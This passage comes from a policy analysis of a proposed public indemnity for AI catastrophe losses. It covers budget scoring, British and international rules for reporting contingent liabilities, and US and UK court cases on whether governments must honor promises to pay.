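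A bill that would have put expected insurance costs into the budget after a trial period failed in the House in May 2000. In 2007, GAO recommended that Congress consider showing such risks more clearly in budget documents. It repeated the point in *Fiscal Exposures* (2019), which counted 148 federal activities that carry these risks.

### Scoring the worked example

Suppose the AI scheme charges developers a total premium of $0.98 billion a year, its expected federal cost at a 1-in-1,000 yearly chance of exhausting the ceiling. Suppose also that after a catastrophe the government pays its $980 billion in ten equal yearly parts of $98 billion, starting in the year it happens. The cash score for ten years works out as follows:

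- Premiums bring in 10 × $0.98 billion = $9.8 billion.
- The expected payment in year one is 0.001 × $98 billion = $0.098 billion.
- In year two the government could be paying for a catastrophe in either year, so the expected payment is $0.196 billion. It grows by another $0.098 billion every year and reaches $0.98 billion in year ten.
- Expected payments total $0.098 billion × (1 + 2 + … + 10) = $0.098 billion × 55 = $5.39 billion.
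- The scheme therefore saves $9.8 billion − $5.39 billion = $4.41 billion.

On an accrual basis the scheme saves nothing, because each year the government collects $0.98 billion in premiums and takes on the same amount in expected claims. The $4.41 billion consists of expected payments for catastrophes within the decade that would fall due after it ends. These sums leave out interest. At 3 percent, a premium of about $0.86 billion would cover the expected claims, because the government would pay most of them years after the catastrophe.

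Small changes in design move the cash score a long way:

| Design | Ten-year cash score | Ten-year accrual score |
|---|---|---|
| Premium, claims paid over 10 years | saves $4.41 billion | zero |
| Premium, claims paid over 20 years | saves $7.1 billion | zero |
| No premium, claims paid over 10 years | costs $5.39 billion | costs $9.8 billion |

A drafter could improve the cash score by making victims wait twice as long for payment. Ignoring interest, the accrual score would not change, because the government would still owe them the same total.

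### Objections to accrual

Critics of accrual point out that it requires an estimate of the probability, which nobody can make well for most federal insurance. Irving distinguished risk, where past data reveal the odds, from uncertainty, where they do not. Life insurance involves risk, while most federal programs involve uncertainty. The odds of an AI catastrophe are much harder to estimate than those of floods or bank failures, which have a history.

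CBO concedes in its 2018 report that accrual estimates are complex, volatile and sensitive to technical assumptions. It considers them more useful under three conditions, and does not recommend them everywhere. The conditions are that cash figures give an incomplete picture of the cost, that the government is firmly committed to pay, and that analysts can project the payments accurately enough. The worked example meets the first two, because the cash score shows a saving where there is none and the scheme would bind the government by law. It fails the third because the 1 in 1,000 figure is a guess, but the cash score uses the same guess, so rejecting accrual would not remove it from the budget.

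Officials could also make a program look cheap by choosing a low probability. A probability ten times lower would cut the expected cost by a factor of ten, and no data would prove them wrong. CBO responds that lawmakers can manipulate cash budgets too, by delaying payments or bringing receipts forward without changing what the government owes. As a safeguard, GAO proposed in 1997 that the models and data be published and reviewed by outsiders.

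Another dispute is whether a budget should count the price of risk. People will usually pay more than the expected loss to avoid a bill that arrives when they are already short of money, and investors who accept such a risk demand compensation for it. The official method for estimating the cost of federal credit leaves this compensation out, while fair-value estimates include it by using market prices where they exist. According to The Bradford Era's *Feds miscalculate 66 billion in costs* (2023), CBO put the lifetime cost of federal loans and guarantees issued in 2024 at $10.9 billion by the official method and $76.7 billion at fair value.

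*Fair Value Budgeting* (2021), a CBO paper, argues that federal credit is suited to this treatment because established methods can estimate the cost. Even those estimates are uncertain, since analysts have to base them on the prices of similar private loans. AI catastrophes have no comparable market, but the correction would still fairly clearly raise the estimated cost, because a disaster that cost the government $980 billion would probably also shrink the economy and tax receipts. A private investor would want more than $0.98 billion a year to take on that risk, so the accrual score of zero probably understates the cost to taxpayers.

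CBO's *Measuring the Costs of Federal Insurance Programs* (December 2018) set out options for using accrual for deposit, flood and pension insurance. Under one option, analysts would publish accrual estimates as extra information and leave the official numbers alone, so that lawmakers could see how useful the estimates were. This would avoid much of the argument over accrual. It seems the most sensible course for an AI scheme, since a rough estimate is safer as a warning than as a number that triggers budget rules.

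### What an average hides

Even with better accounting, the average would be a poor description of what the scheme might do to the budget. At a 1-in-1,000 yearly chance, the probability of ten years without a payout is 0.999 to the tenth power, or about 99 percent. In that case the government collects $9.8 billion and pays nothing. If one catastrophe occurs, the government pays between $98 billion and $980 billion within the decade, depending on the year. No possible outcome is close to the average, a saving of $4.41 billion. The CBO paper *Federal Reinsurance for Terrorism Risk in 2015 and Beyond* (Torregrosa, Beider and Willie, 2015) acknowledges the same problem with terrorism, cautioning that its averages cover "a wide and unevenly distributed set of possibilities".

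An insurer that pools many separate risks can rely on an average, but a government with a single AI scheme would have to run it for many thousands of years before its average payment settled near $0.98 billion. None of the government's other insurance programs could gain enough to offset a $980 billion loss.

The expected cost also doesn't show how much money the government might need at once. A guaranteed bill of $0.98 billion and a 1-in-1,000 chance of a $980 billion bill have the same expected value. The Treasury could pay the smaller bill out of ordinary revenue, but the larger one would take 3.3 percent of GDP. Ten years of saved premiums would cover only 1 percent of it.

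Experience would not correct a bad estimate in time either. A decade without a catastrophe is 99 percent likely if the yearly chance is 1 in 1,000, and about 90 percent likely if it is 1 in 100. Officials would therefore learn almost nothing from such a decade about whether the premium was a tenth of what it should be. They would need about 300 years without a catastrophe to rule out a 1-in-100 chance with 95 percent confidence. TRIA's 24 years without a claim are weak evidence for the same reason. AI systems are also changing so quickly that the risk would not stay the same for even one decade.

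Lawmakers would learn more if the budget showed the largest possible payment beside the average payment. GAO did something similar for terrorism in 2020, when it estimated how much the government would have to pay after a $100 billion attack.

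## Britain's public accounts and the rules for reporting guarantees

Britain reports more than the United States about what its public promises could cost. HM Treasury, the finance ministry, lists many guarantees and indemnities in the national accounts even when it thinks it will almost certainly never have to pay them. A specialist unit estimates the expected cost of such promises every year. One entry in the accounts, a terrorism backstop with no upper limit, is a useful precedent for AI because officials say they cannot quantify it.

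### Getting a guarantee approved

Much of the present system dates from HM Treasury's *Government as insurer of last resort* (2020), which made ten proposals for controlling government guarantees, including a central unit of experts. The government was using guarantees more and more, and the Treasury put the risk to taxpayers at about £200 billion, nearly 10 percent of GDP.

A department that wants to offer an indemnity now fills in a checklist and asks HM Treasury for consent. HM Treasury's *Contingent Liability Approval Framework* covers any commitment to use public funds if an uncertain event occurs. This is broader than the accounting definition, so a promise can need approval even if it never appears on the balance sheet. The department then notifies Parliament, normally 14 sitting days before the promise takes effect. This gives members time to object, but they do not usually vote.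 A promise as large as the one in the worked example would probably need its own Act, as the terrorism backstop did.

The experts work at UK Government Investments, a government-owned company. Its *CLCC guidance* (2023) advises departments to consider charging for guarantees and indemnities that take risk from private firms. UK Government Investments (2025) found that the fees the government collects do not cover the expected cost of all its financial guarantees. Britain therefore has a missing premium too, but its officials calculate and publish it.

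### Pool Re, a promise without a limit

In 1993 an IRA bombing campaign caused such heavy losses that businesses in Britain's major cities could no longer insure their buildings. The government and the insurance industry responded by setting up Pool Re, a mutual that reinsures terrorism cover and now has more than 100 member insurers. Since then it has paid £634 million for 13 attacks.

According to Pool Re's *Annual Report and Accounts 2025–2026* (2026), £13.1 billion would be available to cover losses from a terrorist attack before taxpayers had to contribute. Insurers, private investors and Pool Re's own fund would pay the first £10.7 billion. The remaining £2.37 billion is fees that Pool Re has already paid to the government. But according to HM Treasury's *Annual Report & Accounts 2025–26*, these fees go into the Consolidated Fund, the government's main account. If Pool Re needed the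 money back, the government would probably have to raise it through taxes or new borrowing, so the taxpayer's protection is closer to £10.7 billion.

The government pays without limit for losses above £13.1 billion. HM Treasury's *2025 Retrocession Agreement* (2025), which ministers presented to Parliament under a 1993 Act, commits the Treasury to indemnify Pool Re for net losses above a set retention. Pool Re has never needed this money. If it did, it would have to repay the government over time, but the Treasury can normally demand payment only when Pool Re has a surplus.

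The accounts therefore describe the support as a repayable loan, but Pool Re would struggle to repay it after a very large loss. After a £100 billion attack, the government would advance about £87 billion. Pool Re paid HM Treasury £273 million in fees in 2025–26, and at that rate repayment would take more than 300 years. Pool Re could raise its prices, but many businesses would drop their cover if it raised them enough to shorten repayment substantially.

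### Probable, possible and remote

Accountants treat uncertain payments according to how likely they are. IPSAS 19, the international standard for public bodies, and IAS 37, the company standard that Britain adapts for its public accounts, use essentially the same test:

- The government records a liability on its balance sheet if a past event has left it with an obligation, it will more likely than not have to pay, and it can estimate the amount reliably.
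- It describes the promise in a note if payment is possible but not probable, or if it cannot estimate the amount.
- It may leave the promise out if the chance of payment is remote.

Neither standard gives a number for "remote", but the 1-in-1,000 yearly chance in the worked example would surely qualify, and a 1-in-100 chance very likely would too. The size of the possible bill does not affect the test, so a government following only these rules could leave a $980 billion promise out of its accounts. The accounts would then look the same whether the scheme's expected cost was $0.98 billion or $9.8 billion a year.

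If the catastrophe happened, the liability would rise from zero to about $980 billion in a single year's accounts. Officials would have to record the full amount, discounted only for later payment, as soon as payment became probable and they could estimate it, even if they planned to pay it over ten years.

A promise that counts as insurance comes under a different standard, IFRS 17, which HM Treasury first applied in its 2025–26 accounts. IFRS 17 weights each possible payment by its probability, so a 1-in-1,000 chance of paying $980 billion would add $0.98 billion to the liability, plus an allowance for risk, before counting any premiums.

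HM Treasury's agreements with oil and gas companies show how much the choice of accounting standard matters. At the end of March 2025 it had 109 deeds protecting companies against changes in the tax relief for dismantling their installations. HM Treasury's *Whole of Government Accounts 2024–25* (2026) gave no potential value for them, citing a lack of comparable data. A year later IFRS 17 required an estimate of the remaining cover, and HM Treasury recorded a liability for it for the first time, which greatly increased the reported expense. Officials could evidently produce an estimate when a rule required one, and they might be able to do the same for an AI indemnity, though with even less data.

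### How the accounts show the promise

British departments must also report to Parliament any promises that are unlikely to require payment. The Whole of Government Accounts, which combine the finances of more than 10,000 public bodies, list these promises in a separate note. HM Treasury says accounting standards do not require this reporting, but that guarantees and indemnities are a source of financial risk.

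| Where the promise appears | Amount at 31 March 2025 |
|---|---|
| On the balance sheet, as provisions | £283 billion |
| In a note, as possible payments | £61.7 billion |
| In a further note, as remote payments | £142.4 billion |
| In the notes, described in words only | no figure |

Only about £0.1 billion of the remote promises came due during the year. But the £142.4 billion figure leaves out every promise that officials consider unquantifiable, and some of these may be the largest. It excludes Pool Re because, according to the accounts, terrorist attacks are unpredictable and there is too little historical data to estimate the maximum liability. It also excludes the government's legal liability for claims above the operator's limit after a nuclear accident, which the United States does not take on for its large reactors. Another exclusion is the Ministry of Defence's indemnity against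 claims from anthrax outbreaks on Gruinard, a Scottish island.

HM Treasury could say more about its Pool Re liability than that it is "unquantifiable". The mutual reinsures about £2.3 trillion of property and business income, equal to 78 percent of British GDP. No plausible attack would destroy all of it, but the figure is a rough upper limit, and officials could add the cost of a few scenarios.

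An AI scheme with a ceiling would be easier to report, because the law would fix the largest payment. Scaled to the British economy, the federal layer in the worked example would be about £96 billion. Adding it would raise the note's total for remote promises by two-thirds, an increase that any member of Parliament reading the note would notice.

The same promise would barely change the unit's figures, which measure expected cost. UK Government Investments' *Annual Report on the UK Government's Contingent Liabilities 2026* (2026) puts the expected cost of the government's whole portfolio at £268 billion. Almost 70 percent of that is for cleaning up nuclear sites and compensating injured patients, which the government is fairly sure to pay for in some form. At a 1-in-1,000 yearly chance, the AI scheme would add £96 million a year, less than 0.04 percent of the total.

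The expected cost can also change substantially even if the promises stay the same. Between two earlier editions, it fell from £514 billion to £250 billion, largely because officials changed the discount rate, which converts future payments into today's money. UK Government Investments said the underlying cost had risen.

The auditor has declined to give an opinion on the Whole of Government Accounts for three years running, mainly because data from local councils is missing or unaudited. This is less serious for guarantees, since HM Treasury, not a council, gives the guarantee to Pool Re.

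### Risks that arrive together

UK Government Investments tests its portfolio of guarantees against a bad scenario, because a list of guarantees does not show what would happen if the government had to pay several at once. In 2025 it found that a major economic or financial downturn was a listed trigger for about £18 billion of the portfolio, and that such a downturn would raise the expected cost by about £10 billion. An AI catastrophe could cause such a downturn. The government would then face claims on its business loan guarantees and on the fund that protects the pensions of failed companies, in addition to its debt under the AI scheme.

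The Office for Budget Responsibility, Britain's independent fiscal watchdog, looks at the public finances as a whole. Since 2022 it has published its long-term projections and risk analysis in one annual report, most recently *Fiscal risks and sustainability* (2026). It uses alternative scenarios and probability ranges as well as a central forecast. These methods suit an AI catastrophe better than the accounting test does, because analysts can use them to study the effect on debt without deciding whether the event is remote.

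HM Treasury's *Government Response to 2025 Fiscal Risks and Sustainability Report* lists new guidance on implicit liabilities among its reforms. Under the *Guidance for managing government's implicit liabilities*, issued in November 2025, officials should return the risk to the private sector where possible, or limit it by sharing it. An official who followed this guidance and agreed with Trout that governments already carry an implicit liability for AI disasters would consider requiring developers to hold more capital or insurance before offering them a public indemnity.

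### What other rules require

The rules a country follows determine whether the worked example appears in its public documents. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) publishes a Fiscal Transparency Code, which it uses to assess countries, and a manual for government finance statistics. A 2011 EU directive sets minimum requirements for member states' budgets, and the United States has its own federal accounting standards.

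| Rules | What they ask for | The worked example |
|---|---|---|
| IPSAS 19 | A note if payment is possible, nothing if it is remote | Could be missing |
| British accounts | A list of remote guarantees and indemnities | $980 billion in a note |
| IMF transparency code | All guarantees, their beneficiaries and the gross exposure, every year; for the top grade, also the chance of a call | $980 billion, ideally with the 1-in-1,000 estimate |
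| IMF statistics manual | No liability for a one-off guarantee until the government has to pay, but a memorandum item for explicit promises | $980 billion beside the balance sheet |
| EU directive | Information on contingent liabilities that could have a large effect on public budgets, including their extent | $980 billion published |
| US federal standards | A note if a loss is reasonably possible, generally nothing if it is remote; for insurance programs, expected losses that premiums do not cover | Zero if the premium covers expected losses |

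The IMF and EU rules come closer to what a legislature needs, because they take account of the size of a promise. A promise that could cost 3.3 percent of GDP should appear in the published figures even if payment is very unlikely. The US rule for insurance is better than no reporting, but like an accrual score, it can show zero for a promise of $980 billion.

Australia, like Britain, goes beyond the accounting minimum. Its budget papers list contingent liabilities by department, with separate headings for those that are "significant but remote" and those the government cannot quantify. The nearest American equivalent is the Government Accountability Office's 2019 count of 148 federal activities. The count shows how common such promises are, but a minor indemnity and the insurance of the country's bank deposits each count as one activity, so the AI scheme would add only one to the total.

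### What contingent liabilities have cost

In 2016 Elva Bova and three co-authors at the IMF published a dataset of contingent liabilities that governments in 80 advanced and emerging economies ended up paying between 1990 and 2014. They identified 230 episodes and could estimate the cost of 174. The average was about 6 percent of GDP. Rescues of banks and other financial firms averaged nearly 10 percent, and the most expensive, in Indonesia after the 1997 Asian crisis, cost about 57 percent. Natural disasters averaged less than 2 percent.

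The $980 billion in the worked example is 3.3 percent of US GDP, which is below the average for these episodes. States have often paid more, so the amount in the written promise is not far-fetched. If the government covered everything above the industry layer after a $5 trillion loss, it would owe about 17 percent of GDP, which is high but within the range that Bova and colleagues recorded. Doing the same after a $40 trillion loss would cost 133 percent of GDP, more than twice the share that Indonesia's rescue cost.

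The dataset is a limited guide to AI because it includes only episodes in which the government had to pay, so it cannot show how often a promise costs nothing. Many of the largest costs were also for banks, where a government may get some money back by selling the shares and loans it takes over, whereas paying damages to victims leaves it with nothing to sell.

The timing of the episodes may matter more than their average size. Bova and her co-authors found that the episodes tend to cluster during crises and sharp falls in growth, so governments had to pay when their revenue was already weak, as Ireland did after it guaranteed its banks in 2008. Expected-cost figures don't reflect this timing unless analysts add a stress test.

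### Whether publishing does harm

Some officials worry that reporting the expected cost of a government guarantee against AI disasters raises that cost, because developers might take more risks and claimants might demand more. IPSAS 19 and IAS 37 partly address the worry about claimants by allowing an organisation, in extremely rare cases, to withhold details that would seriously prejudice its position in a dispute.

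This argument is weak for a written indemnity. Developers and insurers would know the terms, having agreed to them, so leaving the promise out of the accounts would hide it only from taxpayers and victims. If the indemnity made developers careless, the remedy would be a higher fee or stricter safety conditions. Pool Re's unlimited guarantee has been public for more than 30 years and has cost taxpayers nothing so far. This is only modest reassurance, because Pool Re's guarantee does not influence terrorists, but an AI indemnity could influence the developer, whose decisions affect how likely a catastrophe is.

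The worry is more reasonable for losses above the ceiling, where the government has promised nothing. Suppose officials published a forecast that, after a $5 trillion disaster, the government would probably pay half of the $4 trillion the scheme does not cover. Investors would start to rely on that $2 trillion, and a later government would find it harder to pay less. Officials can avoid most of this problem by publishing what such a disaster would do to tax receipts and public debt, without forecasting whom the government would compensate.

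Publishing the figures also achieves little if decision-makers ignore them. According to the National Audit Office's *Evaluating the government balance sheet* (2016), a parliamentary committee had urged HM Treasury to make better use of the accounts when taking decisions, particularly about long-term liabilities. The accounts for a given year appear more than a year after it ends, when the government has already signed that year's promises. The maximum payment and expected cost of an AI indemnity would be most useful in the notice to Parliament, while members could still object.

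## United States court cases on whether the government must keep a promise to pay

Even if a government charges for an indemnity and publishes its expected cost, it may be unclear whether anyone could make the government pay. In the United States, that depends largely on who made the promise and how it was worded. Courts have ruled against companies that relied on what officials seemed to have promised, but for companies that relied on a statute, even after Congress tried to stop the payments.

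### What officials may promise

The Treasury can spend money only under an appropriation, a law in which Congress provides money for a purpose. The Anti-Deficiency Act bars federal employees from spending more than an appropriation contains, or from signing a contract for payment before Congress has appropriated the money, unless another law allows it.

An open-ended indemnity violates the Act because nobody can know at signing whether the agency will have enough money to honor it. In 1909 the secretary of commerce and labor asked whether the department could indemnify a railroad for accidents that occurred while federal employees rode small "velocipede" cars along its tracks. The Treasury said it could not, because the cost was indefinite and depended on events that the contract could not define.

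GAO's 1983 ruling *Assumption by Government of Contractor Liability to Third Persons* applied the same reasoning to a standard clause in federal contracts. Under the clause, the government promised to reimburse contractors for deaths, injuries and property damage suffered by other people, without limit, even if the contractor had been negligent. Lawyers from the American Bar Association defended it as a 40-year-old practice. GAO replied that no official could put a maximum price on a human life when signing a contract, and held the clause illegal.

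An agency can avoid the problem in one of these ways:

- It can state a maximum and set aside money to cover it. In 1943 the Maritime Commission got permission to stop buying liability insurance for contractors that tested its ships and to indemnify them itself. It could promise no more than the old policies had covered, and only as far as its appropriations allowed.
- It can limit the promise to whatever money it has left when the loss occurs.
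- It can get a statute. Congress has authorized indemnities for nuclear accidents and swine flu vaccine, and Public Law 85-804 lets the president authorize them in defense contracts.

GAO had recommended the second method in 1982, but the lawyers objected that a contractor might get nothing, and GAO came to agree. The Army had used such a clause when New York militiamen guarded the Winter Olympics, and one of them was hurt. If the accident had happened late in the financial year, the Army might have had no money left to pay. Many injuries early in the year could have used up the budget for the Games. In a later decision, GAO advised agencies to avoid open-ended indemnities, even those with the limiting words.

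An indemnity with a dollar limit still needs an appropriation to cover it. The indemnity in the worked example has a limit of $980 billion, and no agency has close to that much unspent money to set aside, so only a statute could authorize it.

A developer would also be unwise to rely on an individual official's promise of indemnity. According to the Justice Department, a federal employee with authority to sign contracts violates the Act by accepting a website's terms of service that include an unlimited indemnity. If the employee lacks that authority, there is no binding agreement, so the government owes nothing. Federal contracts now carry a clause that makes open-ended indemnities unenforceable unless a statute expressly authorizes them, according to the law firm Jackson Kelly's *Interim Rule Addressing Open-Ended Indemnity and Unauthorized Obligations Is Now Final*.

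### Agent Orange and an indemnity nobody wrote down

The leading case on implied promises is the Supreme Court's *Hercules, Inc. v. United States* (1996). Between 1964 and 1968 the government bought Agent Orange, a herbicide for destroying forest cover and crops in Vietnam, from several chemical companies. It did so under a law that let it compel production, and it dictated the formula and the markings on the drums. Veterans later sued nine manufacturers over illnesses they blamed on dioxin, a toxic by-product in the herbicide.

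In 1984, hours before the trial, the manufacturers agreed to a $180 million settlement. Hercules owed about $18.8 million of it and a smaller company, Thompson, about $3.1 million. The two had also spent more than $9 million on their defense, and they asked the government to reimburse them.

Neither company had a written indemnity, so they argued that the circumstances implied a promise to bear these costs. The Court rejected the claim by six votes to two. Chief Justice William Rehnquist reasoned that a contracting officer who knew the Anti-Deficiency Act would not have agreed to an unlimited indemnity. He added that Congress had passed detailed laws allowing indemnities in particular fields, including nuclear power, and that those laws would be unnecessary if courts could infer an indemnity. When the companies appealed to fairness, Rehnquist pointed out that the injured veterans could not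 recover from the government either.

Justice Stephen Breyer, in dissent, wanted to let the companies try to prove their allegations that the government had known about the danger and kept quiet, and that it had forced at least one of them to produce the herbicide over its objections. He also noted that the rules on indemnities were much vaguer in 1964 than they later became. This is a reasonable objection, since the majority inferred what officials had agreed to from what the law permitted them to agree to. But the majority's reasoning is binding, and it would defeat most claims of this kind. If the government compelled an AI developer to supply a model for military use, the developer would need a written indemnity authorized by statute.

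A written indemnity can bind the government for decades. During the Second World War, DuPont built and ran an explosives plant for the government, which agreed to indemnify it. DuPont later had to pay cleanup costs at the site under an environmental law that Congress did not pass until 1980. A lower court ruled that a predecessor of the Anti-Deficiency Act barred reimbursement, but the Federal Circuit reversed that ruling in *E.I. Du Pont De Nemours and Company, Inc. v. United States* (2004). Unlike the makers of Agent Orange, DuPont could point to a wartime law that gave officials the authority to indemnify it.

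### Why a later Congress might want to break the promise

A statute provides the authority to promise payment, but a later Congress can change the statute, and might want to even if the promise was wise when it was made.

The economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott explained in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977) that the best policy for a government to announce may no longer be the best one to carry out later, even if its aims are the same and nothing unexpected has happened. Economists call this time inconsistency. In one of the paper's examples, a government promises inventors a temporary monopoly, through patents, to encourage them to invent. Once the invention exists, the public would gain more if anyone could copy it, so the government is tempted to cancel the patent. Inventors who expect this will invent less.

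An AI indemnity works the same way. The government gets premiums and safety conditions in return for its promise, and it has already received them by the time a catastrophe leaves it owing $980 billion. Lawmakers could instead spend the money on hospitals and power grids, or decide for themselves which victims to help. If developers and insurers foresee this, they will pay little for the indemnity and accept few conditions.

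Kydland and Prescott's other well-known example concerns a promise not to help. A government may announce that it will not pay for defenses on a flood plain, to discourage people from building there. People build anyway, because they expect the government to protect the houses once they exist. The $1 trillion ceiling in the worked example has the same weakness, even if Congress sincerely means it. Courts can award damages when the government withholds money it owes, but they can do little to hold Congress to a limit on what it pays, because Congress can always appropriate more.

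The risk of higher borrowing costs gives the government a reason to keep its promise. Suppose it owes investors about $30 trillion and could borrow at 3 percent. Borrowing $980 billion to pay the indemnity would add about $29 billion a year in interest. If breaking the promise led lenders to charge an extra tenth of a percentage point on all federal debt, that would eventually cost about $30 billion a year, offsetting the interest saved by not paying. Lenders might react less strongly, however, because they could conclude that a government that broke a promise to AI companies would still repay its bonds.

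### The gold clause cases

During the First World War, the government sold bonds that promised repayment in gold coin "of the present standard of value", which protected lenders if the dollar later lost value. Congress broke that promise in June 1933 by cancelling all such gold clauses, and in January 1934 the president cut the gold content of the dollar by about 41 percent. John Perry, who owned a $10,000 bond, demanded $16,931.25, the number of new dollars that matched the promised gold, but the Treasury offered him $10,000.

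In the 1935 Supreme Court case *Perry v. United States*, Chief Justice Charles Evans Hughes wrote that Congress had exceeded its power by rewriting the government's own debts, and that its power over money did not allow it to do so. The Constitution allows Congress to borrow on the credit of the United States, and Hughes reasoned that this power would be worthless if a later Congress could ignore the terms.

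Perry still received nothing extra. By then the government had taken gold coins out of circulation and restricted gold exports, so Perry could not lawfully have sold the promised coins abroad for more dollars. He had not shown that $10,000 in paper money bought less in the United States than the gold would have. Hughes concluded that paying him more would enrich him unfairly. The government thus avoided damages because it had itself ended the free market in gold.

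About $12 billion of bonds with gold clauses were outstanding. Paying all their owners at Perry's rate would have cost roughly $8.3 billion more. Justice Harlan Stone agreed that Perry should get nothing, but he called the refusal a repudiation and saw no reason to call Perry's right unbreakable while denying him any remedy. Four Supreme Court justices dissented, arguing that the result amounted to confiscation.

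Hughes relied on *Lynch v. United States*, which was decided a year earlier and is closer to an AI indemnity. In March 1933, short of revenue, Congress had tried to cancel certain war risk insurance policies, which were contracts with the government. The Court held that Congress could cut gratuities, meaning benefits it had chosen to give, but could not cancel contracts to reduce spending, even in an economic emergency. On this reasoning, a developer or victim with a contract would be in a stronger position after a catastrophe than someone who only received public aid.

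*Perry* and *Lynch* also suggest how the government could avoid being ordered to pay. People can sue the United States only if Congress consents by statute. Hughes accepted that Congress has no duty to let creditors sue, although the debt would still bind "the conscience of the sovereign". Stone observed that Congress could withdraw the right to sue over gold clauses.

### Savings banks and the risk of a change in the law

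The Supreme Court case *United States v. Winstar Corp.* (1996) arose from a promise made by an insurer that did not have enough money to cover its losses. The Federal Savings and Loan Insurance Corporation (FSLIC) insured deposits at savings banks. By 1985 it had $4.55 billion in reserves, but regulators estimated that closing all the insolvent banks would cost $15.8 billion. So they encouraged healthier banks and outside investors to take over the failing ones.

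The failing banks owed more than they owned, so the regulators offered buyers an accounting concession. Suppose a failing bank has assets of $80 million and owes $100 million. A buyer who pays nothing for it still takes on a $20 million shortfall. The regulators would let the buyer record that $20 million as an asset called supervisory goodwill and count it toward the capital that banks must hold. This cost the government no cash at the time. Regulators arranged more than 300 such mergers between 1980 and 1986 and closed only 48 banks.

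In 1989 Congress passed a law that barred banks from counting this goodwill. Three banks that had relied on the concession were left with too little capital, and regulators seized two of them. All three sued, and the Court ruled 7–2 that the government had broken its contracts and owed damages.

Justice David Souter distinguished the power to change the law from the duty to pay for the consequences. Congress could still ban banks from counting goodwill as capital, and the banks asked only for compensation, not for the Court to block the ban. Souter read the contracts as making the government bear the risk that the rules would change. He added that the government would find it harder to make contracts at all if it could escape them by passing a law. Justice Antonin Scalia reached the same result more simply. He reasoned that governments do not normally promise to limit their own lawmaking,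 but that the government had clearly promised in these contracts how it would regulate the banks.

A contract with an AI developer could likewise commit the government to paying for the developer's loss if Congress later repeals or reduces the indemnity. But before a catastrophe, that loss would be hard to measure, because the natural measure is the price of replacement insurance, and no private insurer sells cover for hundreds of billions of dollars.

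### Health insurers and a debt that Congress refused to fund

The largest of these disputes concerned a program that resembled a small government backstop. The 2010 health care law encouraged insurers to sell policies to people whose medical costs were hard to predict. For the first three years, 2014 to 2016, insurers that did unexpectedly well were to pay the government, and the government was to pay insurers that did unexpectedly badly.

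The statute set the amounts by formula. If an insurer had a cost target of $100 million and actual costs of $115 million, the government owed it 2.5 percent of the target ($2.5 million) plus 80 percent of the costs above $108 million ($5.6 million), for a total of $8.1 million. The insurer bore the remaining $6.9 million of the overrun.

Losses were far larger than gains from the start. In December 2014, before the program's first year had ended, Congress attached a condition, called a rider, to a spending bill to bar officials from using certain money for the program. It added similar riders in the next two years. By the end of the program, the gap had grown to more than $12 billion. The government paid insurers with losses only what it had collected from profitable ones, so each received a fraction of its claim, and the insurers sued for the rest.

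In April 2020, the Supreme Court ruled 8–1 for the insurers in *Maine Community Health Options v. United States*. A *Harvard Law Review* comment of the same name sets out the reasoning. Justice Sonia Sotomayor noted that the statute said the government "shall pay" and did not limit the payments to money collected or appropriated. Congress can create a debt by statute without first providing the money. The Anti-Deficiency Act did not apply because it restrains officials, and Congress itself had made this promise.

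The riders did not cancel the debt either. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2020) quotes one that blocked only money from the spending bill itself and from particular health accounts. Earlier courts had found that a rider suspended an obligation when it blocked money from every source before the government owed anything. Here Congress blocked only some sources, and did so after insurers had earned their payments.

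Justice Samuel Alito dissented, calling the result "a massive bailout for insurance companies". He objected that the statute gave insurers no express right to sue for damages and that the Court had supplied one. The majority answered that a statute requiring the government to pay money normally implies a right to collect it. The comment in the *Harvard Law Review* adds a practical argument that the insurers made to the Court. They said they had charged lower premiums because they trusted the government, and that this had reduced the tax credits the government paid to their customers.

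Four months later, a lower court, the Federal Circuit, applied the ruling in *Sanford Health Plan v. United States* (2020) to payments that Congress had never specifically funded. The law said that the health secretary "shall make periodic and timely payments" to insurers that reduced certain costs for poorer customers, but the government stopped paying in October 2017. The court held that this wording also created a debt, and upheld awards of about $360,000 and $1.23 million to two insurers. It noted that Congress often avoids such debts by limiting a promise to available appropriations or to a specific amount. In companion cases that day, the court allowed for reduced damages where insurers had already made up their losses in other ways.

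These rulings protect people to whom the government already owes money, but they leave a later Congress much freer to change the scheme before a catastrophe. If the AI scheme existed only in a statute, Congress could probably repeal it for future events in one sentence, and nobody would have a claim because no loss would have occurred yet.

### The Judgment Fund

Until 1956, Congress usually had to appropriate money for each court judgment against the federal government before it could be paid. Winners had to wait for the vote, but Congress almost always provided the money. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Congress's Authority to Restrict Monetary Civil Settlements* (December 2025), a 1933 study found only 15 judgments in the previous 70 years that Congress had not funded.

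The Judgment Fund replaced those votes with a permanent appropriation. It is a standing permission for the Treasury to pay final judgments and certain settlements, not a reserve of money. At first it covered awards of up to $100,000, but Congress kept expanding it, and since 1977 it has paid awards of any size, as Figley (2016) told a congressional hearing. According to JD Supra, the unpaid health insurers could collect from it despite the riders.

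Taxpayers for Common Sense's *Judgment Fund Fact Sheet* (2026) counts 113,969 payments from the fund between 2008 and 2025, worth about $60 billion in total, or about $3.3 billion a year on average. A $980 billion award would be more than 16 times that total.

The Bureau of the Fiscal Service's *Judgment Fund*, a Treasury web page, explains that the fund cannot pay an award if another source of money exists, even if that source is too small. The drafters of an AI scheme could therefore make the fund unavailable by accident. Suppose Congress puts developers' premiums in a special account and designates it to pay claims. After ten years the account holds $9.8 billion, and then a catastrophe leaves the government owing $980 billion. Officials could argue that the Judgment Fund cannot pay these claims because the account exists. If that argument succeeded, victims would have to wait for Congress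 to appropriate the other 99 percent.

A similar question came up after *Winstar* about where the money for the banks' damages should come from. The Justice Department's *Appropriate Source for Payment of Judgments and Settlements* concluded that the awards were debts of the old deposit insurer, so the fund that had taken over its obligations should pay them. This didn't change the banks' right to damages, but it mattered to them whether that fund had enough money.

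Congress could also change the Judgment Fund itself by capping payments, excluding AI claims or going back to voting on each award. *Understanding the Judgment Fund*, published by the campaign group Taxpayers for Common Sense, already argues that the fund should not become a source of money for major policy decisions. A payout equal to 3.3 percent of GDP, with no vote after the disaster, would make the case for tighter control much stronger. Limiting the fund would not erase the underlying debt, but it would let Congress decide when to pay it.

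### Britain, where Parliament can cancel a debt

American courts can rule that Congress exceeded its powers, as Hughes did in *Perry*, but British courts cannot strike down an Act of Parliament. No Parliament can bind a later one, so a future Parliament could cancel an indemnity even after a catastrophe had made payment due.

In 1942 British forces destroyed oil installations in Burma to keep them from the advancing Japanese. The owners sued, and in 1964 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, ruled that the government owed them compensation. The next year Parliament abolished the right to such compensation, including for past destruction. Today a court could declare that such a law violated human rights, but the law would remain in force unless Parliament changed it.

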